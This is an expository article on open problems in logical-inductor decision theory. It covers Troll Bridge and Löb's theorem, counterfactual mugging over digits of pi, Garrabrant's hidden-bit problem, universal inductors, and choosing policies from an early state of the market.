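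A proof-based agent has some reason not to cross, because it can't prove that arithmetic is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. Demski is troubled that the agent becomes certain the bridge would blow up, when it should be unsure.

Demski's next agent weighs probabilities and gives probability zero to anything it can refute. It crosses if its probability of crossing is zero, stays if its probability of staying is zero, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected utility, staying if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability rule. Suppose this agent can prove that crossing gives a utility of −10. It then expects crossing to be worse than staying, so only the zero-probability rule could make it cross, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Again, if the bad outcome is provable, it follows that crossing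 leads to it. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing gives −10, so it stays.

The agent refuses to cross however small the loss from an explosion, because it has proved that the explosion would happen if it crossed. Suppose an explosion would lose the agent only a millionth of a unit and a safe crossing would gain it 10. Crossing is then better unless the chance of an explosion is above about 99.99999%.

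Experience doesn't help the agent either. Demski lets it explore at random and learn over many rounds, but has the troll punish exploration too. If the agent can prove that crossing yields −10 on a given round, its estimate for crossing equals that value, however many times it has crossed safely before. It would then cross only because of exploration or the zero-probability rule, and the troll punishes both.

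For agents built on logical inductors, the proof exists only as a sketch. *Troll Bridge* states the result but leaves out the derivation. abramdemski had outlined one in 2017, for an agent that chooses policies from an early state of the inductor, but said the details were unchecked. In the simpler case of LIEDT, suppose that by step n the deductive process has proved that crossing on round n yields utility 0. If n is large enough, the inductor's estimates agree with that proof and the agent prefers to stay. If it crosses anyway, it must be exploring, so crossing does yield 0. By Löb's theorem, crossing yields 0 on every large enough round.

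Two parts of this need more work. First, an inductor's beliefs reflect proofs only from some unknown day onwards, so the agent has to recognise when n is large enough. Demski suggests it could check how close its beliefs are to being consistent. Second, the deductive process has produced only finitely many proofs by day n, while the usual form of Löb's theorem puts no limit on proof length. A version for limited proof searches exists, but it requires extra assumptions because a limited search might miss the proof it needs.

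If the sketch is right, LIEDT might cross safely for a very long time and then stop on the day it finds the proof. After that it would cross only to explore, so every crossing it observed would end in an explosion.

### Whether an inductor must believe the proof

The argument works only if a proof that crossing is bad would make the agent stop crossing. Paul Christiano doubted this in a comment on the 2017 sketch, and suggested imagining a trader that starts with 90% of the market's money and trades to make the agent cross. Demski replied that if the market raises a sentence's price to $1 as soon as someone proves it, such a trader loses all its money when the proof appears. Demski was less sure about inductors whose prices move quickly toward $1 instead of jumping there immediately.

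*Passing Troll Bridge* concludes that the standard inductor of 2016 probably can fail too, because of how its algorithm limits traders' budgets. Once a sentence has a proof, buying shares in it carries no risk, so the budget rule doesn't limit how many a trader may buy. A trader with little money can wait for a proof that crossing is bad, then order enough shares to outweigh all the traders betting the other way. A proof would therefore change the agent's behaviour, as the argument from Löb's theorem requires.

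The same loophole affects Garrabrant's wealthy trader, which kept an agent taking 5 instead of 10. A proof that taking the 10 yields more would let a small trader outbid the wealthy one. The post concludes that Garrabrant's construction does not work as it stands, though it suggests that a suitable ordering of proofs might still steer an inductor to either choice.

To get an agent across the bridge, the post limits how many shares a trader can move in a day according to its wealth. It also adds a rich "enforcer", which buys bets on successful crossings whenever their price falls below 51 cents. The enforcer gains at least 49 cents a share when the agent crosses by choice and loses at most 51 cents when it crosses to explore. Since exploration is rare, the enforcer should grow richer, and it keeps the estimated value of crossing above that of staying. If a proof of an explosion appeared, this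 agent would not believe it at once and would still cross. The step from "provable" to "true" then fails, so the proof never appears.

This result is also incomplete, because it depends on an unproved claim that traders who keep making losing bets against a much richer opponent will almost certainly never catch up. It also assumes that news of explosions does not reach the agent sooner than news of safe crossings. The modified market is not strictly a logical inductor, because some efficient traders can exploit it, but the post argues that it keeps all the good properties proved in 2016.

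Demski later objected to this kind of solution for a different reason. An agent that follows logic loosely may escape the proof by luck, but traders can easily profit from a market that is slow to accept proved sentences. By the usual standards, removing this delay would improve the agent's beliefs, yet it would make its decisions much worse. Demski wanted an agent that could cross while fully accepting whatever it had proved.

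### Whether the troll is unfair

*Musings on Exploration* argues that Troll Bridge is an unfair test because the troll attacks the agent's ability to run randomised trials, which are a powerful way to learn what causes what. The essay finds a similar weakness in nearly all the standard methods it considers for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to learn which of several slot machines pays best. If a method sometimes acts at random, a troll can punish the random actions. If it gives a bonus to actions that yield useful information, a troll can blow up the bridge whenever the bonus for crossing is large. A person might also fail if the troll punished the thought of doing something unusual just to see what happens.

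The essay makes one exception, for Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It has no separate exploration step for a troll to detect. A commenter replied that the method is still vulnerable because it picks its beliefs at random. The essay's author partly conceded the point. A troll could blow up the bridge whenever the method crosses even though crossing is not its highest-ranked action.

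These examples make a good case about bad early beliefs, but they do not rebut the argument from Löb's theorem. Demski agrees that punishing a simple reinforcement learner for exploring is merely unfair. If that learner starts out expecting a safe crossing, it crosses, gets its reward and keeps crossing. In Troll Bridge itself, the agent ends up refusing to cross, whatever it believed at first.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* adds that it must seem as if the agent could cross safely if it tried. A troll could make every reinforcement learner fail by also punishing any crossing that lacked a record of earlier successes, because no learner could begin such a record. But the learners would then be right not to cross, so their failure would not be evidence of a flaw in their reasoning.

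Demski objects that the logical agent's reasoning is circular, and explains this with chess. Suppose a player sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. The player then reasons that only bad players put their queen in danger, that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move must therefore be a mistake. But whether a move is bad depends on its consequences, so a player who predicts terrible play after a move only because they have already decided it is bad learns nothing about the move.

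Eisenstat had made a related criticism in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which contains the original form of the problem. Garrabrant had conjectured that short proofs identify the real consequences of an action. In Eisenstat's counterexample, a short proof links an action to a bad result that intuitively doesn't seem to be a consequence of it. The proof starts from the action and infers that the agent's proof search must have succeeded. This inference is valid but runs from effect to cause, and predicting what an action would bring about should involve reasoning only from cause to effect.

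Some readers defended the agent, and one argued that it is right to expect an explosion if it crosses. An agent that acts only on proof would cross only after proving the bridge safe, which would require it to prove its own consistency, and only an inconsistent theory can do that. Demski came to accept that the proof-based agent might be reasoning sensibly, but did not accept this of the probabilistic agent, which could have crossed as a calculated risk. In Demski's experience, the central disagreement with defenders of proof-based decision theory is over whether an agent can reasonably think that its action controls whether arithmetic is consistent.

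Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". In both problems, a hidden fault makes an action more likely and causes harm, so an evidential agent avoids the action. The tickle defence helps an agent that can feel its craving to smoke, but a consistent agent has no similar way to tell whether its logic is sound, because it can't prove its own consistency.

Giving up the chicken rule would not solve the problem, because the rule protects agents from the spurious proofs in the choice between 5 and 10, which Demski considers far more common than trolls. A commenter proposed that the agent stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof. Demski answered that the proof is so short that the agent would have to stop while its beliefs were still too poor to act on.

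### Keeping counterfactuals apart from proofs

Demski later argued, in 2021, that the agent should have two estimates for each action, the ordinary conditional expectation and a counterfactual expectation, which estimates what would happen if the agent took the action. The agent should choose by the counterfactual expectation. Demski argues that the two should agree in every situation that actually arises, because otherwise a bookmaker can exploit the agent. But the agent should not calculate the counterfactual expectation from the conditional one.

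Suppose that the agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations are both 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. To run the argument from Löb's theorem, assume that the agent has proved that crossing yields −10. Its conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. The agent then crosses because it expects a good result, and the troll leaves the bridge intact. A proof that crossing is bad no longer implies that crossing is bad, so Löb's theorem does not apply. The agent never finds such a proof, and its two expectations never differ.

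A troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever an agent acted on a counterfactual expectation that differed from the conditional one. Demski replies that this troll would punish every agent that did not decide by conditional expectations, and those that did would refuse to cross. No agent could get across, so refusing would not be a mistake.

In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, a reader worried about an agent that could ignore a proof about its own payoff. Demski accepted this as necessary for the agent to cross. The agent would learn its counterfactual expectations from experience, such as many safe crossings of similar bridges, and would not have to change them to match a proof about something that never happened.

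*Pitfalls with Proofs* (2022), an introduction to the problem, adopts the same solution. A reader asked whether the agent could escape by allowing a 0.1% chance that it would not act as a proof predicted. The author agreed that this could block the argument but, quoting Demski, called it an ad hoc fix.

Demski had not found a way to construct such an agent. If the rules for counterfactual expectations are too loose, the agent may keep two-boxing against a perfect predictor, as in Demski's Newcomb example. If they are too strict, a proof about crossing will also change the counterfactual expectation, and the agent will refuse to cross the bridge. One suggestion is a new kind of conditional bet whose price does not respond to proofs that the condition implies a particular result. The agent would probably still need the chicken rule, but it could then cross because the bet made crossing look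 good, and that would be enough to block the argument.

More recent work leaves the problem open. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents keep their own properties over time. They note that Löb's theorem creates an obstacle for purely logical agents that does not arise for agents that reason with probabilities. But the argument at the bridge still applies to a probabilistic agent if it believes whatever it can prove.

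In a January 2026 discussion under *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct*, a commenter proposed an approach called MUPI to avoid logical counterfactuals. A MUPI agent is unsure which program it is running, and it evaluates an action by updating its beliefs as if it had taken that action. This kind of conditional reasoning leads Demski's agents to refuse to cross the bridge, so a MUPI agent that also believed proofs about its own behaviour might refuse too.

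## Counterfactual mugging when the coin is a mathematical fact

In counterfactual mugging, LIDT refuses to pay however accurate the predictor is, and exploring carries no extra penalty. Suppose Omega makes its offer every round, asking for $100 on tails and giving $10,000 on heads if the agent would have paid on tails. The deductive process receives the result of the toss before the agent chooses, so LIEDT and LICDT both compare their options given tails. Given tails, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, whether the agent acts deliberately or explores. Each time an agent explores by paying, it sees the loss again, so both agents refuse.

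The rewards for paying come on different rounds from the payments. Suppose exploration makes the agent pay 1% of the time, and Omega accounts for this when predicting what the agent would do on tails. Over 10,000 rounds, the coin lands tails about 5,000 times, and the agent pays $100 on about 50 of those rounds. On about 50 of the 5,000 heads rounds, Omega predicts that exploration would have made the agent pay on tails, and gives it $10,000. Exploration therefore costs the agent $5,000 and earns it $500,000. But an estimate conditional on tails leaves out the gains, because they all come on heads rounds, where the agent has nothing to decide.

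A designer could fix this by withholding the report of the toss until the agent had chosen a rule. P_n would then assign heads a probability of about 50%. If the inductor had learned how much each rule earns, "pay on tails" would come out ahead by $4,950 in expectation. This works because the inductor learns the result of an ordinary coin toss from a single sentence, all at once.

### Nesov's logical coin

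In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaced the coin toss with a digit of pi. Omega announces that it has computed the 10,000th decimal digit, which is 8, and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid in the even case. A mathematical fact used in this way is called a logical coin, and the problem is called logical counterfactual mugging. Nesov wanted to undermine the intuition that a mathematical truth, unlike a coin toss, could not have turned out otherwise.

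Omega needs a way to find out what the agent would do if the digit were different. Nesov proposes that Omega alter the agent's program. Suppose the program works out the parity of the next digit, which is 5, and pays only if the digit is odd. Omega replaces the parity calculation with the answer "even", runs the altered program and sees that it doesn't pay. The agent therefore doesn't get the $10,000, although the digit is odd. A direct prediction, with the parity calculation left in place, would have been that the agent pays.

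Readers doubted that such surgery always makes sense. One asked whether the agent should also pay if the coin were the parity of 0, and how Omega could work out what would happen if 0 were odd. Nesov replied that a program's knowledge of a distant digit comes from a single procedure, which Omega can replace, while its knowledge of whether 1 is even is far more pervasive and so much harder to change. Another comment distinguished what a program would do if the digit were even from what it would do if someone told it that the digit was even, which matters for logical inductors. The first question may have no definite answer, because the program computes the digit and the digit is odd, but anyone can answer the second by running the program on that input.

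### Learning the coin before Omega speaks

If the digit lies far beyond the agent's computing power, the agent learns it only from Omega's announcement. The announcement is then an observation, and the remedy for the ordinary coin applies. The difficulty arises when the inductor learns the digit before Omega announces it. On day n, an efficient trader has time polynomial in n to prepare its orders, which is enough to compute the nth digit of pi, so the day-n price of "the nth digit is even" approaches its truth value as n grows. The digit at position 2^n takes too long to compute by known methods. If there is no shortcut, the price of the corresponding claim about that digit stays near 50% until the deductive process or a later trader determines the digit.

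The price can move without any report of the digit, because traders who can compute digits make money by trading on them. Their orders also affect the prices of related sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a long series of groups of seven sentences, with exactly three true in each group. The inductor learns to keep each group's prices adding up to about 3, so a fall in one price pushes the others up. An agent that wanted to forget whether one of the seven sentences is true would also have to undo the resulting changes in the other prices.

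The inductor may also learn part of the answer. In the discussion under *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Demski imagines a mugging that turns on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime, and asks how many rules of thumb about primes the agent should use. To put figures on this, suppose the number is near 10^100, and that Omega asks for $100 if it is composite and offers $10,000 if it is prime. Agreeing beforehand to pay is worthwhile if the number has more than a 1 in 101 chance of being prime. About one number in 230 of that size is prime, so an agent that knows only the size should refuse. If it notices that the number is odd, the chance rises to about 1 in 115, still too low. If it also notices that the number isn't divisible by 3, the chance rises to about 1 in 77, and it should pay. If it then runs a full test and finds that the number is composite, it will refuse again. An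 updateless agent has to stop using such facts at some point, and Demski sees no natural place to stop.

A weak agent may be unable to tell how hard the coin is to settle. A commenter in the same discussion modelled the problem with an agent that searches short proofs, an Omega that searches proofs of medium length, and a coin that only a long proof can settle. The agent finds a short proof that paying loses $100 if the coin falls one way and gains $10,000 if it falls the other, so it pays. But it pays only because it can prove nothing as good about refusing. For all it knows, a medium-length proof might show that the coin fell in its favour. The statement "if the coin fell the other way, the agent pays" would then have a false premise, so Omega could prove it of any agent, and every agent would get the reward. An agent limited to short proofs cannot rule this out. Demski replied that an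 inductor could guess from experience that a coin is hard, and the commenter accepted that this might work.

In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Garrabrant describes the difference between an ordinary coin and a mathematical one. In the usual models with an ordinary coin, the agent is as capable at the start as it will ever be, so it can write down what to do after heads and after tails, and its later self only has to look up the instruction. With a mathematical coin, the later agent is more capable than the earlier one. The earlier agent can't list every fact its successor might discover, so it has to choose a complicated program to run later and hand control to something it doesn't fully understand.

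### Garrabrant's hidden bit

Garrabrant had already given the problem a formal version, as the second of the obstacles in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. The agent uses the inductor P_n, and the predictor uses a different and much more powerful one, Q_n. Each round has a bit b_n, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. P_n knows b_n and Q_n doesn't. The agent again outputs 5 or 10, and its utility is

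U_n = (A_n + b_n·100·Q_n(A_n = 5 | b_n = 0))/1000.

Taking the 5 when b_n = 0 corresponds to paying Omega, and costs the agent 0.005. When b_n = 1, the agent can receive up to 0.1 on top of the value of its own choice. The amount is proportional to the probability Q_n gives to the agent taking the 5 if b_n is 0. If Q_n predicts the agent correctly, and leaving exploration aside, the four possible policies bring these utilities:

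| Policy | When b_n = 0 | When b_n = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Always take the 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Take the 5 only when b_n = 0 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| Take the 5 only when b_n = 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

The agent should take the 5 when b_n = 0 and the 10 when b_n = 1. Instead it settles on the 10 in both cases and averages less than a fifth of what it could have had. When b_n = 0, U_n is A_n/1000 and doesn't depend on the prediction, so the 10 is better by 0.005. When b_n = 1, U_n depends heavily on a prediction of what the agent would have done if b_n had been 0. The agent's present action doesn't affect that prediction, so the 10 is again better by 0.005.

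The argument for b_n = 1 assumes that exploring in that case is not evidence that the agent would also have explored when b_n = 0. If a single outside coin instead fixed the exploratory action for both cases, and Q_n could predict that coin, then exploring by taking the 5 when b_n = 1 would coincide with a large prize. LICDT would learn to take the 5 when b_n = 1 and would still take the 10 when b_n = 0, which is the worst policy in the table.

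The bits stand in for hard mathematical facts. Garrabrant uses sentences that the axioms of Peano arithmetic neither prove nor refute, and sets each one true or false at random. A digit of pi wouldn't work because Q_n is so much more powerful than P_n that it would work out any digit the agent knew. However long Q_n computes, it can't derive b_n, so it gives the bit a probability of 50%, as an ordinary inductor does with the parity of a digit it can't yet compute. Q_n eventually receives each bit, but only after a delay that grows very fast, much as a slow calculation would eventually produce a digit.

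P_n receives the bit both from its deductive process, which reports all the bits up to b_n by day n, and through the traders it has to withstand, which can look up the same bits. (This needs a small change to the definition of a logical inductor, which normally allows only computable deductive processes and traders.) Deleting the report of b_n would therefore not remove the bit from the prices, because traders with access to it would keep betting. The same is true of mathematical facts that the inductor has learned to predict.

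In another respect the bit is easier to handle than real mathematics. Garrabrant stipulates that Q_n predicts exactly what the agent would do if given a false value of the bit. The agent's response is well defined because b_n = 0 contradicts no theorem. A false digit of pi would contradict one, so the predictor would need something like Nesov's surgery.

Garrabrant admits that the set-up may seem contrived but argues that the same pattern is common. Someone with nothing to hide may decline to answer a question, even though people may think less of them for it, so that declining reveals nothing when they do have a secret. Poker players bluff with weak hands for a similar reason.

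### Why a stronger predictor is no cure

If the agent doesn't know b_n either, the problem resembles Newcomb's problem with a powerful predictor. Q_n predicts exploration, so exploring by choosing the 5 brings (5 + ½ × 100)/1000 = 0.055 on average, while exploring by choosing the 10 brings 0.010. The agent should therefore settle on the 5, not on the 10 as stated in Garrabrant's post. Telling the agent b_n lowers its average from 0.055 to 0.010.

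In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that foresees exploration fills the box according to the action the agent actually takes, so the agent can learn what one-boxing brings by exploring. Q_n predicts just as well, but it predicts what the agent would do if b_n were 0. The agent takes the predicted action only in rounds where b_n is 0, and it can win the prize only in rounds where b_n is 1. Since no round combines the two, exploration can't show the agent that paying is worthwhile, and making Q_n more accurate doesn't change this.

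### Why the agent cannot go back to its prior

An updateless Bayesian agent would use its prior to choose its policy and would take the 10 only when b_n = 1. A logical inductor's early prices are not a prior in this sense, because conditioning P_1 on the theorems proved by day n does not give P_n.

The early prices may also be worthless. A logical inductor can have any finite number of bad days, so the definition places no constraint on P_1, or even on P_1000. Demski and colleagues call the resulting prior "terrible" and its judgements basically arbitrary. In Nesov's problem, a policy of paying is worthwhile if the digit has more than about a 1% chance of being odd. If P_1 happened to give that a probability of 0.5%, an agent that relied on P_1 would refuse to pay, although paying is an excellent bet when odd and even are equally likely.

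Prices change in response to new theorems, but also as traders gain or lose money and new traders enter the market. Conditioning on the opposite of a known fact doesn't reverse these other changes. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem about conditional prices doesn't help either. If the axioms prove that a digit is even, adding "the digit is odd" makes the theory inconsistent, and the theorem then guarantees nothing useful.

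Defining an observation is also difficult, because a person who thinks longer about pi can change their mind without receiving any new input. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's whole list of prices as its observation, and a policy as a rule that assigns an action to every possible list. To compare policies, the agent needs a probability for each list it might later have. But a sentence stating all the prices in a list is far longer than any sentence the market prices at the time. Eisenstat has proposed a modification called Bayesian Logical Induction, which adds rules for these oversized sentences so that each change in the prices counts as a Bayesian update. Demski and colleagues think this solves the size problem but leaves others, such as how to estimate the results of each policy sensibly.

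Even an agent with a good prior should sometimes use what it has learned since. Demski and colleagues show this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at first. Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses before the one that counts. Omega then asks for $10 if the coin lands heads, and if it lands tails, pays $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it really saw, the agent does best by using them and paying unless they put the chance of heads above 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent does best by ignoring them and always paying. So the agent should use a piece of evidence when Omega's simulation keeps it fixed. Demski and colleagues would like an agent that is uncertain about mathematics to behave this way too, which would limit the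 damage from its bad prior, but they don't yet know how to build one.

### Universal inductors

Garrabrant had tried to supply a proper prior. *Universal Inductors* defines a universal inductor as a computable sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of 0s and 1s. Each bit represents a basic sentence and is 1 if the sentence is true. The sequence must also be a logical inductor over an empty deductive process, one that never reports a theorem. An ordinary inductor's prices need to be fully consistent only in the limit, but a universal inductor has a probability distribution at every step. Conditioning it on what Peano arithmetic proves gives a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic, and conditioning it on what set theory proves gives one for set theory. Garrabrant hoped that an agent could use the unconditioned distribution as its prior and so be updateless about mathematics.

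*A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* describes an agent of this kind. One part produces a list of mathematical facts. The other part chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under the universal inductor, where a policy assigns an action to every list the first part might produce. Garrabrant objects that a universal inductor represents uncertainty about which theory is true, while a logical coin calls for uncertainty about what a computation will output.

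An inductor that has never been given the axioms of arithmetic can still recognise the digits of pi, because a short program prints them and simple strings get more probability. A string that matches pi for a very long time and then departs from it is more complex, so it gets less. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, an essay that grew out of a discussion with Demski, applies this to a counterfactual mugging in which the coin is a distant binary digit of pi. In the limit, the inductor gives the whole binary expansion of pi some probability c greater than zero. As n grows, the probability of the first n digits falls towards c. Given those n digits, the probability that all the rest also match pi is c divided by the probability of the first n, so it tends to 1. If c is 0.001 and the first n digits have a probability of 0.00101, it is already 99%.

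So the agent in effect knows how the coin fell when it chooses its policy. If the digit means Omega will ask for money, the agent's policy is to refuse. If it means Omega will give money, the policy is to pay if asked, which costs nothing because Omega won't ask, and the agent collects the prize. The essay describes this as the best possible result, though whether an agent should pay at all is disputed. The behaviour isn't updateless, because the agent's policy is to pay only when Omega won't ask.

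Omega might try to restore the agent's ignorance by tampering with the simulated agent's calculation of the digit. Nesov's surgery assumed that a single procedure does this calculation. In an inductor, the traders together use every efficient method of calculating pi, including methods nobody has invented yet. Some methods work on encrypted data, some estimate digits by random sampling, and some check themselves and report an error if anything has changed. To keep every trader from detecting the tampering, Omega would have to falsify any mathematics that could reveal it, and eventually all of mathematics.

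### Wanting to be bound in advance

Garrabrant thinks the hidden-bit problem is important mainly because of what the agent would want before it learned the bit. At that point it knows that it will later take the 10 either way, and expects 0.010. It would expect 0.055 if it could bind itself to take the 5, and 0.0575 if it could bind itself to take the 5 only when b_n = 0. It should be willing to give up almost 0.0475 to bind itself to that second rule.

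A decision theory is reflectively stable if an agent that follows it does not want to switch to another. LIDT is not reflectively stable. If the predictor foresees exploration, an LIDT agent that could commit itself before the bit was known would learn to do so, for the same reason that it learns to take the 5 when there is no hidden bit. Garrabrant adds that such instability makes it harder for people to understand what the decision theory will end up doing.

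*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives the argument in terms of an AI that writes its own successor. The successor will face the mugging over the millionth digit of pi, and will have enough computing power to work out the digit. The AI cannot work out the digit itself, and only has to decide whether the successor should pay when asked. Saying yes is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that gives each parity a probability of 50% values the bet at $4,950 and says yes. But if the AI's own decision theory would refuse to pay once it knew the digit, the AI has a reason to give its successor a different theory. To avoid this, it would apparently need a fixed set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it kept using whatever it later proved. It would then have to pay even when the digit's parity had become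 as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4, a conclusion the essay describes as startling.

With ordinary uncertainty, an updateless agent can avoid the conflict. Demski wrote in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) that no theorem showing this was known, and Demski and colleagues proved one the next year. It applies to an agent that chooses its whole policy using a fixed prior, in problems where utility depends only on outward behaviour. For any policy that involves rewriting itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without the rewriting and is worth just as much, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The argument depends on the fixed prior, which a logical inductor doesn't have.

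One commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* argued that reflectively unstable theories aren't worth studying, because an AI wouldn't keep them for long. Demski answered that combining updatelessness with logical induction is "difficult at best" and may be impossible, so researchers might have to give up reflective stability and find another way to get what they wanted from it. The main fix so far is a compromise. In Demski's version, the agent chooses its policy from an early state of the inductor, and it comes to pay whenever the coin is too hard for that early state to compute.

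## Choosing a policy from an early state of the inductor

The idea of choosing a policy early began as an attempt to fix exploration. LIEDT and LICDT learn an action's results by taking it when nobody expects it, but an agent does better in Newcomb's problem when it is expected to take one box. In *Predictable Exploration*, Demski asked what an agent would learn if others could foresee its exploration.

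### Exploring in the open

The simplest version replaces the agent's exploration rule with a public schedule. A predictor then knows when the agent will one-box to explore, and fills the opaque box on those rounds. In Demski's version of the problem, the agent would see a payoff of 9 from one-boxing, compared with about −0.9 when its one-boxing was unpredictable.

Demski saw two obstacles. First, the agent's own inductor can also predict the timetable. On a round marked for one-boxing, it gives two-boxing a probability near zero, so its estimate of what two-boxing would bring is again a ratio of two tiny numbers. Second, opponents can exploit a predictable agent. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An opponent who foresees that the agent will cooperate can defect, and the agent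 then learns from its experiments that cooperating leads to poor results.

To deal with opponents, Demski proposed exploring over policies instead of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, a policy can be a rule that sets the agent's probability of cooperating according to its estimate of the other player's. One such rule, NicerBot, cooperates slightly more often than it expects the other player to, for example with probability 61% when it expects 60%. This gives the other player a reason to cooperate more, and two NicerBots push each other towards full cooperation. Demski admits that LIEDT and LICDT would defect against NicerBot anyway, and that a shrewd opponent could reward some policies and punish others until the agent adopted one that suited the opponent.

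Demski uses an earlier market to get good estimates from exploration that others can foresee. Exploration only has to be unpredictable to the inductor that makes the choice. If the agent chooses with a market that has run for far fewer than n steps, that market can't predict a rule based on its own prices, but anyone who can compute for n steps can. Choosing actions this way would make the agent less intelligent, because it would ignore everything it learned later. The agent can avoid this by using the early market to choose a policy that acts on the later market's beliefs.

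### How policy selection works

abramdemski turned this into a definition. Let f be a function that grows much more slowly than n, such as the logarithm, and let m = f(n). Let Π_n be the set of policies available on round n, where each policy is a program that reads the prices P_n and outputs an action. The agent then computes:

- best_n = the policy p in Π_n with the highest value of E_m(U_x | f(x) = m and policy_x = p)
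- policy_n = a random member of Π_n if the exploration rule fires, and best_n otherwise
- A_n = policy_n(P_n)

The formula refers to a round x instead of n because, at step m, traders may not yet be able to trade sentences long enough to contain the number n. The round x is specified only by f(x) = m. If f is the base-2 logarithm, rounded down, every round from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151 has m = 20, so the market at step 20 makes one estimate per policy for all of them. Demski thinks this does little harm, since the policy can consult P_n about the actual round. The definition also assumes an inductor that withstands traders with exponential instead of polynomial running time.

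The set of policies has to keep growing so that it eventually includes the best one, but it can't grow too fast, because an agent that picks the highest of many rough estimates will tend to pick one that is too high. If the set grows slowly enough, a trader can correct this. For example, if the chosen policies are overestimated by 0.05 on average, the trader can't tell exactly which policy the agent will choose, but it can bet against every policy whose estimate is within 0.01 of the highest, and it profits until the overestimate disappears. Demski didn't calculate how slowly the set must grow, but thought it quite likely that some rate would work.

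One of the available policies is to take the action with the highest expected utility according to P_n, so an agent that chooses its policy using the early market can still behave like LIDT when committing in advance gains nothing. Even when the agent chooses a different policy, that policy is usually a short program that relies on P_n for most of the computation.

### What it does on the standard problems

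When choosing between 5 and 10, the agent learns to take the 10 because exploration gives the early market accurate estimates for each policy. The agent's advantage over LIDT appears in problems with a predictor.

When Newcomb's predictor uses P_n, the inductor has had ample time to compute which policy was selected using the market at f(n). If that policy is one-boxing, P_n gives one-boxing a probability close to 1, and the agent earns about 9. If it is two-boxing, the agent earns about 0. Exploration reveals this difference because P_n also predicts exploratory policies. LIEDT averaged 0.09 against the same predictor.

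In Agent Simulates Predictor, where the predictor runs the inductor for only g(n) steps, the agent does well if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n). The predictor can then reproduce the choice of policy and respond to it, while the early market can't yet calculate the prediction. Suppose again that the opaque box holds up to 10 and the other box holds 1:

- If the predictor fills the opaque box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the best policy is to one-box just over 95% of the time. The box is always full, and the agent averages about 10.05.
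- If the predictor puts in an amount proportional to that probability, a policy of one-boxing with probability p earns 10p + (1 − p) = 9p + 1. The best policy is to one-box every time, for 10.

LIDT earns 1 in both cases. A policy can randomise in the same way as the exploration rules, by using sentences that refer to their own prices. But if f grows so fast that the early market can calculate the prediction, the agent will treat the box's contents as fixed and two-box, as LIDT does.

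In a comment on *Predictable Exploration*, Demski explains why the same trick doesn't work for an agent that reasons by proof. Such an agent could one-box by always stopping early enough for the predictor to prove what it will do, but it would then lose the benefit of longer thought on every other problem. To stop early only when that helps, it would need to reason at a stage early enough for the predictor to follow, yet late enough to verify that the predictor's results are sound. Demski thinks that limits related to Löb's theorem make such a stage very unlikely. An inductor doesn't need this verification, because it can learn from experience to trust a predictor that uses stronger axioms.

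In XOR blackmail, the agent correctly refuses to pay, even against a perfect blackmailer. It chooses its policy using the early market, before the letter enters the deductive process, so it compares paying with refusing over all rounds, including those in which no letter arrives.

In logical counterfactual mugging, the agent learns to pay as long as the coin is too hard for the market at f(n) to predict, because that market gives paying the higher expected value. The same method should also work on Garrabrant's hidden bit. On day m, the deductive process has reported the bits only up to b_m, so the early market's prices don't yet reflect b_n, but the policy chosen from them can look up b_n in P_n. The agent can then take the 5 only when b_n = 0 and average 0.0575, compared with 0.010 for LIDT.

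Another example from abramdemski shows that choosing a slow f may not be enough. A creator examines an agent's program and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but prefers planting to never having existed. If the early market is uncertain whether the agent exists, the agent chooses to plant. But the deductive process might include sensory data, or axioms about the agent, that show it has already been created. Planting then seems only to make the agent worse off. So the result also depends on what goes into the deductive process and when. Policy selection also fails at Troll Bridge for every f that keeps growing.

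### The choice of f

A slower-growing f covers more coins but makes the agent choose its policy using a less informed market. On round one trillion, an agent whose f is the square root of n consults a market that has run for a million steps. If f is the base-2 logarithm, the market has run for about 40 steps, and if f takes the logarithm twice, about 5. The definition of a logical inductor doesn't limit how bad the prices can be at any of these stages. Suppose the prices are too poor to use until step 100. The agent then starts choosing sensibly at about round 10,000 with the square root and about round 10^30 with the logarithm.

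No growing f keeps the agent paying over the same fact forever. If the inductor settles the 10,000th digit of pi by step 50, an agent that uses the logarithm for f refuses to pay over that digit from about round 2^50 on. Demski's result instead concerns coins that become harder to predict as n grows. A constant f would keep the agent ignorant of the digit, but the agent would then choose all its policies using a market that never improved.

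Demski thinks the trade-off is real. An agent that pays over easier coins has to take stranger possibilities seriously, because it chooses its policy from an earlier state, when it has ruled out fewer of them. Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because the theory gives no rule for how early that state should be, but also says that it cleanly solves more problems than any other known trick.

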